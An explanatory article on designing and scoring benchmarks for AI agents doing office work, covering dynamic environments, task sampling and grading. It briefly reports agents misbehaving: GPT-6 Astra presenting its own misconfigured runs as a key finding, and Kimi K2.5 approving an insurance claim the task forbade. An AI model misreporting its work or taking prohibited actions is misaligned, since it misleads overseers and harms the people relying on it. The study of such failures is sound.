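# Static and dynamic benchmarks for AI agents doing digital work: how to measure competence, adaptability and collaboration with people

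## What a benchmark of digital work is, and what "static" and "dynamic" mean

A benchmark of digital work is a collection of work tasks, such as writing a report, correcting a spreadsheet or repairing a program, with a method for marking the results. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to measure how well AI agents do work that people are otherwise paid to do at a computer. An agent is a large language model, the sort of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that is given tools and a goal and acts over many steps. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines digital work as work on digital objects (files, applications, records). It describes delegation as a sequence in which the requester states the job, the agent acts on the objects, and a check compares the result with the request. A benchmark repeats that sequence under controlled conditions.

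In November 2025, seven employees of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, published a benchmark of their own. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes existing benchmarks as "largely static, synthetic, or domain-limited" and says they therefore give little insight into how agents perform in changing, economically meaningful settings. The claim needs testing, because it comes from people presenting an alternative and because its adjectives name separate faults. A benchmark of invented tasks can still include frequent interruptions, for example, and one made of real client jobs can stay unchanged for years. "Static" is the hardest of the adjectives to check, because researchers use its opposite, "dynamic", for several different designs.

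### The parts of a test

A chatbot takes in a message and returns text. An agent also acts on a system outside the conversation, called its environment, and what comes back (a search result, an error message, a changed file) affects its next step. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats the environment as the most basic difference between chatbots and agents. For office work, the environment consists of the files, applications, data and people, real or simulated, that the agent can observe and affect.

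The scaffold, which many writers call a harness, is the software between the model and the environment. It supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and budget. A test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The scaffold can have a large effect on the score. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks. For one model, GLM-5.3, the share of tasks that earned full marks was 13.5 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. Each combination ran only once, so luck may account for some of that gap, but a model's score is hard to interpret if the scaffold isn't reported.

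A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a grader is the program, language model or human expert that applies those criteria. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

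### One run, from brief to score

In an invented example, a coffee wholesaler wants its monthly sales report for March. The brief is for a two-page report with total sales, a table by region, a chart and the five largest customers, plus a draft email to the sales manager. The agent finds a folder with the March order workbook, the February report and a page of reporting rules. It has tools to read and write files, run calculations and save email drafts.

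The scaffold passes the brief to the model, which proposes a first action, perhaps opening the workbook. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the contents, the model proposes another action, and the loop continues until the agent declares the job finished or exhausts its budget. Then the grader goes to work. Xu, Du and colleagues write the two halves of a run as

(T, E₀) → (τ, E, O)  and  S = V(T, E₀, τ, E, O).

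T is the task and E₀ is the starting state of the environment. The run produces τ, the sequence of actions and feedback, along with a later state E and an outcome O. In this example, O is the report and the email draft. The verification V compares all of this with the requirements and produces the assessment S.

A benchmark's designers choose how V scores a half-finished job. Yao and colleagues give an example close to the coffee wholesaler's, in which an agent cleans sales data and four modules of the task are graded separately. Their score is Q = g · Σ wⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ is 1 if module j passes and 0 if it fails, the weights wⱼ add up to one, and g falls to zero if the agent breaks a safety rule such as tampering with protected files. The agent passed three modules but failed the reporting module, which had a weight of 0.21, so the run scored 0.79. The same run would score zero under a strict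 rule that counts a job only when every required part is right.

One run is also a small sample, since a model may succeed once and fail the next time with identical files. An agent that succeeds in 75 percent of attempts at a task has only about a 42 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³). That chance matters more to the wholesaler than whether the agent can succeed once. Benchmark scores are averages over many tasks and, in careful work, over several attempts at each.

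### Three things called "dynamic"

In the first version of the sales report, every agent gets the same March workbook, rules and brief, whenever it is tested. A benchmark built entirely this way is a fixed suite. Its environment is static because nothing changes it except the agent, whose edits to files persist. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the assumption behind most existing test environments. Static tasks can still be long and difficult. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) classes WebArena, SWE-bench and OSWorld as static, and they require an agent to navigate working websites, repair real software and operate a desktop computer.

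In the second version, called a refreshed suite, the maintainers replace the coffee wholesaler with a furniture importer that has its own workbook and brief. The new job may reflect newer demand, and its answer cannot have been in any model's old training data. But the importer's files don't change during the run, just as the wholesaler's didn't. The same is true when a language model writes the new tasks. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) notes that systems that generate large numbers of new requests typically leave the environment's tools and rules unchanged. A refreshed suite can therefore test an agent on many unfamiliar jobs without ever interrupting it.

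The third version uses March again. After the agent has added up the orders and begun the chart, the wholesaler's accountant replaces the workbook because a cancelled order was listed among the sales. This is an outside event, meaning a change during the task that the agent did not cause. It may come with a notification, or it may be silent, so that the agent learns of it only by looking at the file again. If the agent doesn't look, its report will have the wrong total. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 tasks built around disruptions of this type, such as a fare that changes while the agent is buying the cheapest ticket.

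When an event occurs during a task, the grader must update the requirements that the event affects and keep the rest. Yang and colleagues give the example of booking a meeting. If the user moves it from 15:30 to 16:00, the correct booking time changes. If the room becomes unavailable, the agent must find another way to hold the meeting at the original time, because nobody has authorised a new time. Likewise, the accountant's correction changes the correct total for March but not the request for a regional table.

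In the fourth version, the agent completes the March report undisturbed and returns a month later to write the April report. Between the two jobs, the reporting rules have changed to count a sale on delivery instead of on order, but nothing changes while the agent is working. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to turn 89 command-line tasks into chains of four or five successive releases. In one chain, the agent must always publish a web page at a given address on a server, but the deployment method, file path, permissions and policy on code branches change from release to release. The environment stays fixed within each release, so the benchmark is dynamic across tasks and static within each task.

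Changes between tasks can also be unannounced. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), an agent decides a sequence of cases using rules it has to work out. At some point the rules change, so that one factor that mattered is replaced by another and a second factor starts to count in the opposite direction. Such designs depend on the agent carrying something over from earlier cases. April is just another fixed task if the agent starts it with no memory of March and the new rule is in the folder.

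### A person in the test

The fifth version adds the sales manager, who reads the first draft and comments that the chart should compare March with February. The workbook, the rules and the list of tasks may all stay fixed. Including a person is a separate decision from changing any of these, so designers can add a person to any of the other versions.

Many benchmarks use a simulated user, a language model that plays the client or customer, as τ-bench does for customer-service conversations. Its successor, τ²-bench, also lets the simulated customer operate parts of the shared environment that the agent cannot reach, so the agent is not the only one changing the environment. Hui and colleagues still class the benchmark as static. That label makes sense if "dynamic" means a disruption that overturns a plan, but less so if it means any change the agent did not make. A reader therefore has to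 check what changes in a benchmark rather than rely on the label.

| Benchmark | Tasks replaced over time | Environment changes during a task | Tools or rules change between tasks | A person takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | No | No | No | No |
| SWE-bench-Live | Yes | No | No | No |
| UpBench | Promised | No | No | Experts comment after failed attempts |
| STT-Arena | No | Yes | No | Simulated user, answers questions only |
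| EvoArena, command-line part | No | No | Yes | No |
| τ²-bench | No | Yes, through the simulated user | No | Simulated user |

On this grid, the Upwork team's complaint was mostly accurate about the best-known benchmarks of its time. Xu, Li and colleagues list seven widely used benchmarks whose tasks do not evolve at all, including WebArena and SWE-bench. Of the seventeen earlier tool-use benchmarks that Hui and colleagues compare with their own, only four have an environment in which time passes continuously. Both groups chose their comparisons to show how a new benchmark differed, so neither list is a neutral survey. The complaint is also less true of newer benchmarks. Yang and colleagues name several from 2026 that change during the task, including Gaia2, whose simulated world carries on while the agent works. UpBench itself addresses the complaint only by promising new jobs, and nothing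 in a job changes while an agent works on it.

### Adaptability and collaboration

Writers use "adaptability" loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, lists an "adaptability delta", which is an agent's score with a few worked examples minus its score with none. That measures how much examples help, and an agent could do well on it without facing a change in conditions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what the wholesaler needs. It defines adaptation as "task-consistent recovery", meaning that the agent revises its approach to suit the new conditions and still completes the original job.

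A slightly wider working definition of adaptability is the ability to keep or regain success after a change in the environment, the tools or the rules, with success judged by the requirements in force after the change. The definition includes regaining success because the initial loss can differ from the lasting loss. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) followed 20 models through 26 changes in 18 environments and found that kinds of change with similar initial drops were followed by different recoveries several tasks later. The kinds of change occurred in different environments, so the comparison cannot establish why the recoveries differed, but it does show that a single measurement straight after the change would miss part of the result.

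Adaptability is therefore a comparison, between performance with and without the change or before and after it, and a single score on a fixed suite supplies only one side. One might still hope that the missing side follows from the score. Singh and colleagues tested this by altering command-line environments so that a previously successful method no longer worked, while the goal stayed the same and remained reachable. On one set of 140 task pairs, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5 percent of the original tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 89.4 percent. On the altered tasks the order reversed, with 61.9 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 74.2 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The original score was not useless, since the four models that led on the original tasks also took the first four places on the altered ones. It just could not tell a buyer which of two strong agents would cope better. (The size of the drops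 means less than the order, because the researchers kept only changes that defeated a known solution.)

Collaboration should be defined by both what a person and an agent achieve together and how much human effort it takes. Suppose the manager spends three hours correcting the coffee wholesaler's report until it is flawless, but could have written it alone in two. The collaboration wasted an hour of the manager's time. Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, show how to measure both result and effort in data analysis. Their test for the result is L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI)), where L is the loss, or distance from a good answer. The pair must do better than either member working alone. They count the person's interventions separately because "attainment alone hides human cost". They have so far tried the measures only on a simulated analyst, which shows that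 the formulas work but not how people behave.

A fixed suite that agents take alone doesn't measure how well a person and an agent perform together or how much effort the person puts in. The joint result is also not easy to infer from solo scores. *ChatBench* (2025) compared people answering test questions alone, people answering with an AI model's help, and the model alone. The model's accuracy on a question was only weakly correlated with how much it improved people's answers (0.26 or 0.27, depending on whether people first tried the question themselves). Predictions from a formula combining the person's and the model's solo accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.63 with their accuracy together. These were short questions in a chat window. The results may differ for hours of work on shared files, but there is no obvious reason why prediction would be easier there.

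Part of the reason is that errors differ in how easily a person catches them. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) lists several things that decide joint performance, including complementary strengths, well-judged trust and the way human and machine failures interact. Suppose one agent often misspells customers' names and another occasionally leaves out a whole region's sales. The second may score higher alone, but a manager will spot the misspelled names at a glance and may well sign off work with the region's sales missing.

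## Choosing the work to test

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of a larger body of work, and how designers draw it limits what a score can mean. Suppose the coffee wholesaler reads that an agent completes 70 percent of office tasks. Whether that figure applies to a monthly sales report depends on which office tasks the designers started from, how they picked among them and which they threw away.

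It helps to make these choices in order, starting with the claim the score should support. The claim should be a sentence somebody might act on, such as "this agent can prepare routine sales reports for small wholesalers without help". It determines the population, which is all the work the claim covers, including the awkward cases where a workbook is missing. The designer then needs a rule for sampling that population, filters to remove tasks that are unsafe to publish or impossible to grade, and a record of the removed tasks.

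The rule for sampling tasks can change an agent's average score considerably. If an agent scores S_d on each kind of work d, its score for the whole population of work is Σ w_d·S_d, where w_d is the share of that kind of work in the population. For example, an agent that scores 80 on programming and 40 on administration averages 76 on a benchmark with nine programming tasks for every administrative one, but would average 44 in a company with the opposite mix. Reweighting the scores by w_d corrects this error, but only if the benchmark includes tasks from every kind of work.

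Filters cause a similar problem. If they remove a share r of the population, then

S_all = (1 − r)·S_kept + r·S_removed.

If filters remove 40 percent of the task population and an agent succeeds on 70 percent of the remaining tasks, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 42 to 82 percent. Readers need r to calculate this range.

### How UpBench chose its 322 jobs

UpBench starts with jobs that clients posted on Upwork and paid for, which is good evidence that somebody wanted the work. Yi and colleagues kept only fixed-price jobs with a single milestone (one delivery and one payment) and clearly defined requirements. They excluded hourly projects because the scope and the quality of the outcome would be ambiguous. Expert freelancers from the relevant field then labeled each remaining post for whether it had enough context to be completed as written and whether it contained personal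 data. Another expert checked the jobs that qualified. Yi and colleagues describe the resulting 322 jobs, in eight categories from translation to engineering, as simple, well-defined and of low complexity.

Each rule has a decent reason. A single delivery gives graders one thing to mark, and researchers shouldn't circulate strangers' personal data. But the rules also shape the sample. Every job was completed and paid for, so the benchmark leaves out projects that the client and freelancer abandoned.

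The completeness rule is UpBench's biggest weakness as a test of collaboration. If a stranger can complete a job from the post alone, the job needs no substantial follow-up questions. If the coffee wholesaler had asked for "a report on our March sales, like last time", the post would fail the rule, because a stranger doesn't know what last time's report looked like. A good freelancer would ask for the February report, check whether cancelled orders count and perhaps send a rough table before writing the rest. This is an ordinary job, and much of the difficulty is finding out what the client wants. A post that passes the rule has already settled those points, so it tests whether an agent can follow a specification. The agent has little reason to notice a gap, ask the right person a useful question or change course after the answer.

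The other rules remove more of the same kind of work. UpBench excludes hourly contracts, which suit projects whose scope emerges as people talk, and projects with a series of milestones, which let the client react to a partial result. The experts also had no access to the original messages between client and freelancer. This protected privacy, but the experts could not check whether a job that looked complete in its description had taken many messages to finish.

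UpBench does involve people later, when experts comment on failed attempts. This measures how well an agent uses corrections on a job that was clear from the start, which is a useful but small part of working with a client. UpBench doesn't report how many jobs each filtering rule removed. It describes the personal-data label as an aid to quality control and "analysis of data sensitivity", so it is unclear how strictly the label was used as a filter. UpBench therefore supports a claim about small, clear jobs with one delivery, but nobody can extend that claim to freelance work in general without knowing r.

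### Sampling by occupation

OpenAI's GDPval starts from economic statistics instead of a marketplace. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), the designers took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and identified 44 occupations that involve a substantial amount of digital work. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, of which 220 are public. An average of five people contributed to each task. The reviews included a basic check that each task seemed complex enough to need substantially more than five minutes. The tasks took professionals about seven hours on average.

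This method clearly identifies the occupations the benchmark covers. How well the tasks represent the work within each occupation is less certain, because the experts devised them rather than sampling them at random from a record of what people in those jobs had done. Because every occupation has 30 tasks, an unweighted average also gives small and large occupations equal weight.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from existing benchmarks and examines which occupations they cover. The researchers collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and compared them with O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their duties. They arranged O*NET into a tree of work domains, with 23 job families at the top, and a tree of skills, with 41 categories at its finest level. To save money, they sampled large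 benchmarks in small batches until new tasks added little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks to map. GPT-5 read each task's instructions and listed every branch that applied. Two human annotators checked 90 of the mappings, and agreement among them and the model was about 90 percent.

The researchers then compared the number of tasks in each domain with US employment and total pay. Computer and mathematical work dominates the benchmarks but accounts for 7.6 percent of employment. The neglected domains include several where most of the work is already digital:

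| Domain | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to designers favouring work whose instructions are easy to write and whose results are easy to verify. Benchmark tasks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which together represent less than 5 percent of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Interaction with other people is largely absent, though most jobs involve it. Some of the concentration is unavoidable, because almost any task for a digital agent involves working with a computer. The shortage of interaction is harder to justify, and UpBench's filters have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

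The study's coverage figures look better than this, but readers should treat them with care. Together the benchmarks cover 56.5 percent of the domain tree and 85.4 percent of the skill tree. GDPval, the broadest single benchmark, covers 47.8 percent and 58.5 percent. The domain percentages are all multiples of 1/23, so they appear to count job families, and 47.8 percent would be 11 of the 23. If so, a single matching task makes a whole family count as covered. Readers can use coverage to find kinds of work that are missing, but not to judge how well a benchmark tests the work it includes.

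GDPx is a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, a research firm best known for its work on the chip industry. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to select fields by GDP or O*NET category, as GDPval and another broad benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, do. In their view, many tasks can't justify the price of the strongest models, so a benchmark that tracks those models should concentrate on the fields where the models will matter most. GDPx therefore has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. That is a reasonable choice for its stated purpose, but a coffee wholesaler looking for help with sales reports would learn very little from it.

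### Sampling what people want to hand over

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to GDPval in *JobBench*. They argue that choosing tasks by economic value measures how well an agent can replace somebody, and that designers should also consider which duties workers would like to give up. They started from WorkBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the duties of their own occupation from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted an AI agent to take them over. Li and colleagues took occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages and selected 35. Within these, they kept duties that also rated above 3 and that a digital test could present and grade. They built 130 tasks from those duties.

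How the work is chosen changes the content of the tasks. Reporters in the survey most wanted to hand over checking facts against source material. One JobBench task therefore has the agent reconcile several years of water-quality data with federal guidance before it assembles an editorial package. In the GDPval task that Li and colleagues use for comparison, the agent receives a finished packet of sources and must produce an edited article. A sales manager might likewise be glad to hand over reconciling orders but keep the commentary.

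JobBench departs less from economic sampling than its framing suggests, because wages still help determine which occupations it includes. The agents also work for up to an hour with nobody to consult. The benchmark measures whether an agent can do work that people would like to delegate, but not whether those people end up better off.

A single rating also misses distinctions in how people want to delegate work. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) separately judged how much of the work an AI should carry out, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead and who should make the consequential decisions. A manager could give "prepare the monthly report" the top rating and still insist on approving every figure, a step that a task based on the rating alone would leave out.

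Li and colleagues report that 71 percent of candidate tasks survived an automated audit, a review by annotators and a trial run. In the trial run, several agents attempted each task more than once, and the researchers kept a task only if the attempts together had passed more than 90 percent of its rubrics. This catches faulty marking criteria and impossible requests, but it also removes sound tasks that no current agent can do, which raises scores.

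APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, tends toward the opposite choice. Brand and Burnham report that its reviewers used language models to make the tasks harder, and that it is unclear how this affected their resemblance to actual work. The best agent scored 45.9 percent on JobBench's harder half when the benchmark appeared, and the best score on APEX-Agents was 30 percent in February 2026. Both sets of tasks were selected or altered for difficulty, which is reason enough not to attribute the gap to the kind of work.

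### What self-contained tasks leave out

Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of past freelance projects, and found that all three use well-defined, relatively self-contained tasks. The agent receives one prompt, works without speaking to anybody and hands in one set of results. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the information the task needs. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, including duplicates and half-finished projects, though Brand and Burnham could not tell how realistic the clutter was. None of the tasks come with a company's wider policies, processes or strategy.

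Brand and Burnham still expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. They think an agent with a very high score would be an excellent assistant for isolated tasks, but a person would still have to plan, delegate and check the work. They compare the change such an agent would bring to the one coding agents brought to programming.

Epoch AI later tried to close some of the gap by testing agents on its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and research design. Each model had roughly the context a new employee would receive, plus its own workspace and Google account, and attempted each task once without human help.

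*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. This is the share of rubric items met, using the standards Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100 would mean that the organisation could safely automate the task, but a score of 65 does not mean that agents could take over 65 percent of the work. Hong and colleagues wrote that a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of the six newer models tested met the employee standard.

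The failures show that this test included unstated requirements, which a marketplace sample tends to leave out. A client who posts a job for strangers has to write down the important requirements, while employees pick up much of what they need from files, past work and the purpose of a project. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic from many examples of Epoch's style, it crammed in too much information, while a staff designer produced a clean, simple chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model may produce) so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A client who had asked only for a completed experiment and a written summary might have accepted the result.

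Workplaces also have chores that are too small or too dependent on internal systems to advertise. An earlier self-test, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, included moving an article from Google Docs to the organisation's website and to Substack. The agent completed part of the Substack version but had trouble with the footnotes.

The Epoch test covers only 11 tasks at one research organisation, which also set the standard. It bans human help, so it tests for context, tools and judgment but not collaboration. The researchers also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to find what remains for people to do. But if designers keep removing tasks as agents master them, the average score can stay low while agents take over more of the job, so each release needs to list the tasks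 removed.

Work outside salaried jobs can also lack context, and a benchmark designer can deliberately keep those gaps. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, which sells data for training and testing AI, has 50 environments with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one case, a client asked whether to sell a home in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly found that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break, but did not mention that the client would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. UpBench's completeness rule would tend to favour a job post that asked about the deadline explicitly.

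### Realism against privacy, cost and repeatability

Realistic tasks are harder to share because business files contain names, prices and private correspondence. Brand and Burnham point out that removing such details may make the data simpler. Designers can use substitutes instead. In the harder half of Li and colleagues' JobBench, about 52 percent of the reference files come from public records and the rest are synthetic. An organisation can also test agents privately on its own files without simplifying them, but outsiders then have to take the result largely on trust.

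Cost limits the number of tasks and attempts. On AA-Briefcase, a knowledge-work benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the average cost per task ranged from about 4 cents for DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 for Claude Fable 5. At $31 a task, one pass through a suite the size of GDPval would cost about $41,000, and five attempts at each task over $200,000, excluding human grading. The same money could pay for many repeated attempts at a small set of realistic tasks, but 11 tasks are weak evidence for claims about an occupation.

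Access to the live web makes tasks more realistic but harder to repeat. Over half of GDPval's tasks involve research that relies on it. Among the public tasks, Brand and Burnham found two whose sources had become inaccessible and about 5 percent that assume a date now in the past. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period had not yet begun, but an agent tested today can look up what happened. APEX-Agents avoids the problem by running without web access, but this also removes a tool most office workers have.

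No single set of tasks can meet all these demands, and designers don't need one that does. A large, self-contained suite is good for comparing models at reasonable cost. A dozen private tasks from a particular workplace, with the usual files and the usual gaps in information, would be better evidence for deciding whether to hand over a job there to an agent.

### Recording the choice

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose a one-page record that lets a reader see which work a benchmark represents and how much of it the score checks. It has four fields. For the first, they grouped O*NET's task statements into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis, record-keeping and coordination. For the coffee wholesaler's report, the record might look like this:

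| Field | What the designer records | Entry for the March report |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work | Analysis |
| Tested setting | Materials, tools, the agent's role and the point where the work starts | Order workbook, February report and rules supplied; agent works as an assistant; nobody answers questions |
| Required work product | What the next person or system needs | Report with total, regional table, chart and five largest customers; draft email |
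| Evaluated result | What the score checks | Total, regional table and presence of a chart |

It helps to compare the last two rows. The brief requires the five largest customers and an email, but the scoring covers neither. Hua and colleagues call this an evaluation gap, because the grading ignores a requirement in the task or the benchmark's own claim. The designer should add the missing checks or narrow the claim. The sales manager's sign-off is part of the real workflow, but neither the brief nor the claim mentions it, so it marks a scope boundary. The score is still valid for the report, but it provides no evidence about the approval process.

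In one of their real cases, taken from the software benchmark APEX-SWE, the agent must write a script that uploads a given list of users to online storage. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts, which uploaded invented users, only the first row, or scrambled email addresses. All three passed the benchmark's six tests, but one extra check, which compared the uploaded rows with the original list, caught them all. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of the same type, they found that an agent could alter established data and still pass.

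GDPval has both kinds of omission. In one task, the agent plays a federal grant manager and writes a tool to assess the risk applicants pose. The prompt requires the tool to work for every type of applicant, but the public rubric doesn't check this, which is an evaluation gap. A real grant office would also need sign-off and archiving, but these fall outside the benchmark's claim.

Filling in the record takes some judgment. When a second author independently coded three cases, the two codings agreed fully on 7 of 12 fields and partly on the other 5. After the team clarified its definitions, a third author agreed fully with the final version on 10 of 12. Both checks were small and were done by people who helped design the system. Even a debatable entry is useful, though, because readers can identify the specific claim they disagree with.

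The four fields describe the tasks that remain in a benchmark but not those that designers removed. A fifth field could list each filter with the number of tasks before and after it. For UpBench, that would include the number of posts that experts rejected as incomplete, which would roughly indicate how often freelancers need to ask a question before starting work.

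## Grading the finished work

Suppose an agent hands in the coffee wholesaler's March report with the right total, a full regional table and a readable chart, but the draft email quotes February's sales. That could count as a failure, a near miss or a good piece of work, depending on who or what grades it and how the marks are combined into a score. These two choices can change a benchmark's overall score by tens of percentage points.

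### Four kinds of grader

A program can grade the work when somebody can specify the required value or end state in advance. *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, includes a shopping task in which a script checks only the final price the agent reports, since an agent is unlikely to reach the right price without using the website correctly. *ClawMark* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,537 small programs to grade office work spread over several simulated days. These inspect the files, emails, calendar entries, knowledge base and spreadsheets that the agent leaves behind. The team released a task only if its checks gave identical verdicts in two separate reruns on the same end state. Programs are easy to rerun and give consistent verdicts, but a faulty check repeats the same mistake every time, and programs can't assess whether a report's commentary would help a sales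 manager.

Expert grading against a rubric suits work that can take many forms but has requirements a trained person can check one at a time. UpBench uses this method. Its instructions to freelancers call for criteria that a grader can verify in a minute or two and prohibit words such as "professional" and "high-quality". Such criteria should help graders agree, but they leave out taste, polish and communication, which Yi and colleagues acknowledge also influence whether a client accepts the work.

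Graders can consider structure, style and relevance as well as accuracy when they compare a model's deliverable with a professional's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave experts the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables to rank. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading a single model on 220 tasks, with nine comparisons per task, takes about 2,000 hours of expert time. Removing the labels also doesn't fully hide who did the work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

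In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark of past freelance projects, reviewers make the more practical judgment of whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as satisfying the brief at least as well as the professional's. Three reviewers each decide whether the work fails, meets or exceeds that standard, and the majority determines the result. In both benchmarks the result depends on the quality of the professional's work, so an agent could beat a careless professional and still produce a report that nobody should use.

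A language model judge can read free text and is much faster and cheaper than an expert. It is suitable when the designer has compared its grades with people's on the same kind of work. GDPval's automated grader, built on GPT-5, shows some of the limits. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader lacked internet access or could not run the necessary software, among other reasons. The grader also agreed less with experts when it assessed OpenAI's stronger models, which is consistent with earlier evidence that models tend to rate their own answers higher.

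One task can use several graders. For the March report, a program could check the total and the regional table against the order workbook, while an expert marks the commentary.

### Completion rate and partial score

Each UpBench job has between 5 and 20 criteria, and the expert who writes them gives each one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Invented example for the March report |
|---|---|---|
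| Critical | The client cannot accept the work without it | Total sales match the order workbook |
| Important | The work should meet it | Report lists the five largest customers |
| Optional | Desirable but not essential | Chart also shows February |
| Pitfall | A fault the work must avoid | Report reveals customers' bank details |

A grader then marks each criterion as a pass or a fail, or skips it if it doesn't apply or the grader lacks the means to check it. Yi and colleagues turn the marks into two scores. For N jobs,

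completion rate = (1/N) · Σⱼ cⱼ

partial score = (1/N) · Σⱼ (criteria passed on job j ÷ all criteria on job j)

where cⱼ is 1 if job j passes every critical and important criterion and 0 otherwise. The partial score has no weights, so a wrong total costs as much as a missing optional comparison with February. The completion rule also has a gap. The instructions describe a pitfall as something the work must avoid if the client is to accept it, but the rule mentions only critical and important criteria. Read literally, a report that revealed customers' bank details could still count as complete.

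The two scores can differ widely. Suppose two agents each do the same ten jobs, and each job has ten required criteria. Agent A meets nine criteria on every job, so its partial score is 90 percent and its completion rate is zero. Agent B meets all ten on five jobs and five on each of the others, so its partial score is 75 percent and its completion rate is 50 percent. An employer who can't use unfinished work gets five usable jobs from B and none from A. But A might still be the better choice if the missing item is always an email that takes a minute to write. The completion rate treats that omission the same as a wrong sales total, so a reader also needs to know which criteria the agent failed.

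Completion rates also depend on the number of required criteria. An agent with an independent 90 percent chance of meeting each criterion would complete 59 percent of jobs with 5 required criteria but only 12 percent of jobs with 20. One benchmark may therefore have a lower completion rate than another only because its designers divided the work into more criteria.

ClawMark has between 6 and 29 checks per task, and Meng and colleagues report both kinds of score. Theirs differ slightly from UpBench's, because the partial score weights each check by importance and full success requires every check to pass. The leading models come out in a different order on each:

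| Model | Weighted partial score | Tasks fully done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.0 | 0% |

The ranking of the top models is uncertain in both columns. The figures come from one run per model, and when Meng and colleagues ran two of the models three times, the partial scores varied by 1.0 point for GPT-5.4 and 2.8 points for Kimi K2.6. The 1.2-point gap between the two Claude models could easily be luck, as could the difference between 14 and 20 completed tasks out of 100, which is only about one standard error. But luck can't explain the much larger difference between the two columns, where an agent that meets three-quarters of the requirements finishes a fifth of the tasks at best.

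Partial scores can also make a forbidden action look like a minor error. In one ClawMark task, Kimi K2.5 approved a car-insurance claim before the technical report arrived, which the task prohibited. The check had a high weight, but the violation lowered the task's score only from 58.1 to 48.8 percent. A designer who wants such an act to count as a failure needs a rule like Harness-Bench's, which sets the whole score to zero.

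### How well graders agree

Researchers usually evaluate an automated grader by comparing how often it agrees with a person to how often two people agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict 1 if the grader prefers the agent's work, 0 if it prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is the average of 1 − |H − A|, where H is the human verdict and A the automated one, so a tie against a clear preference earns half credit. Agreement was 70.8 percent between two experts and 65.7 percent between an expert and the automated grader.

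The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because two graders who picked among the three verdicts at random would score about 56 percent. The experts scored about 15 points above that and the automated grader about 10, so the automated grader lost roughly a third of the experts' advantage over guessing. The experts' score also shows that people who know the occupation often disagree about which of two deliverables is better, so a benchmark needs several graders per task. UpBench has no comparable figure, because Yi and colleagues did not measure agreement between their experts.

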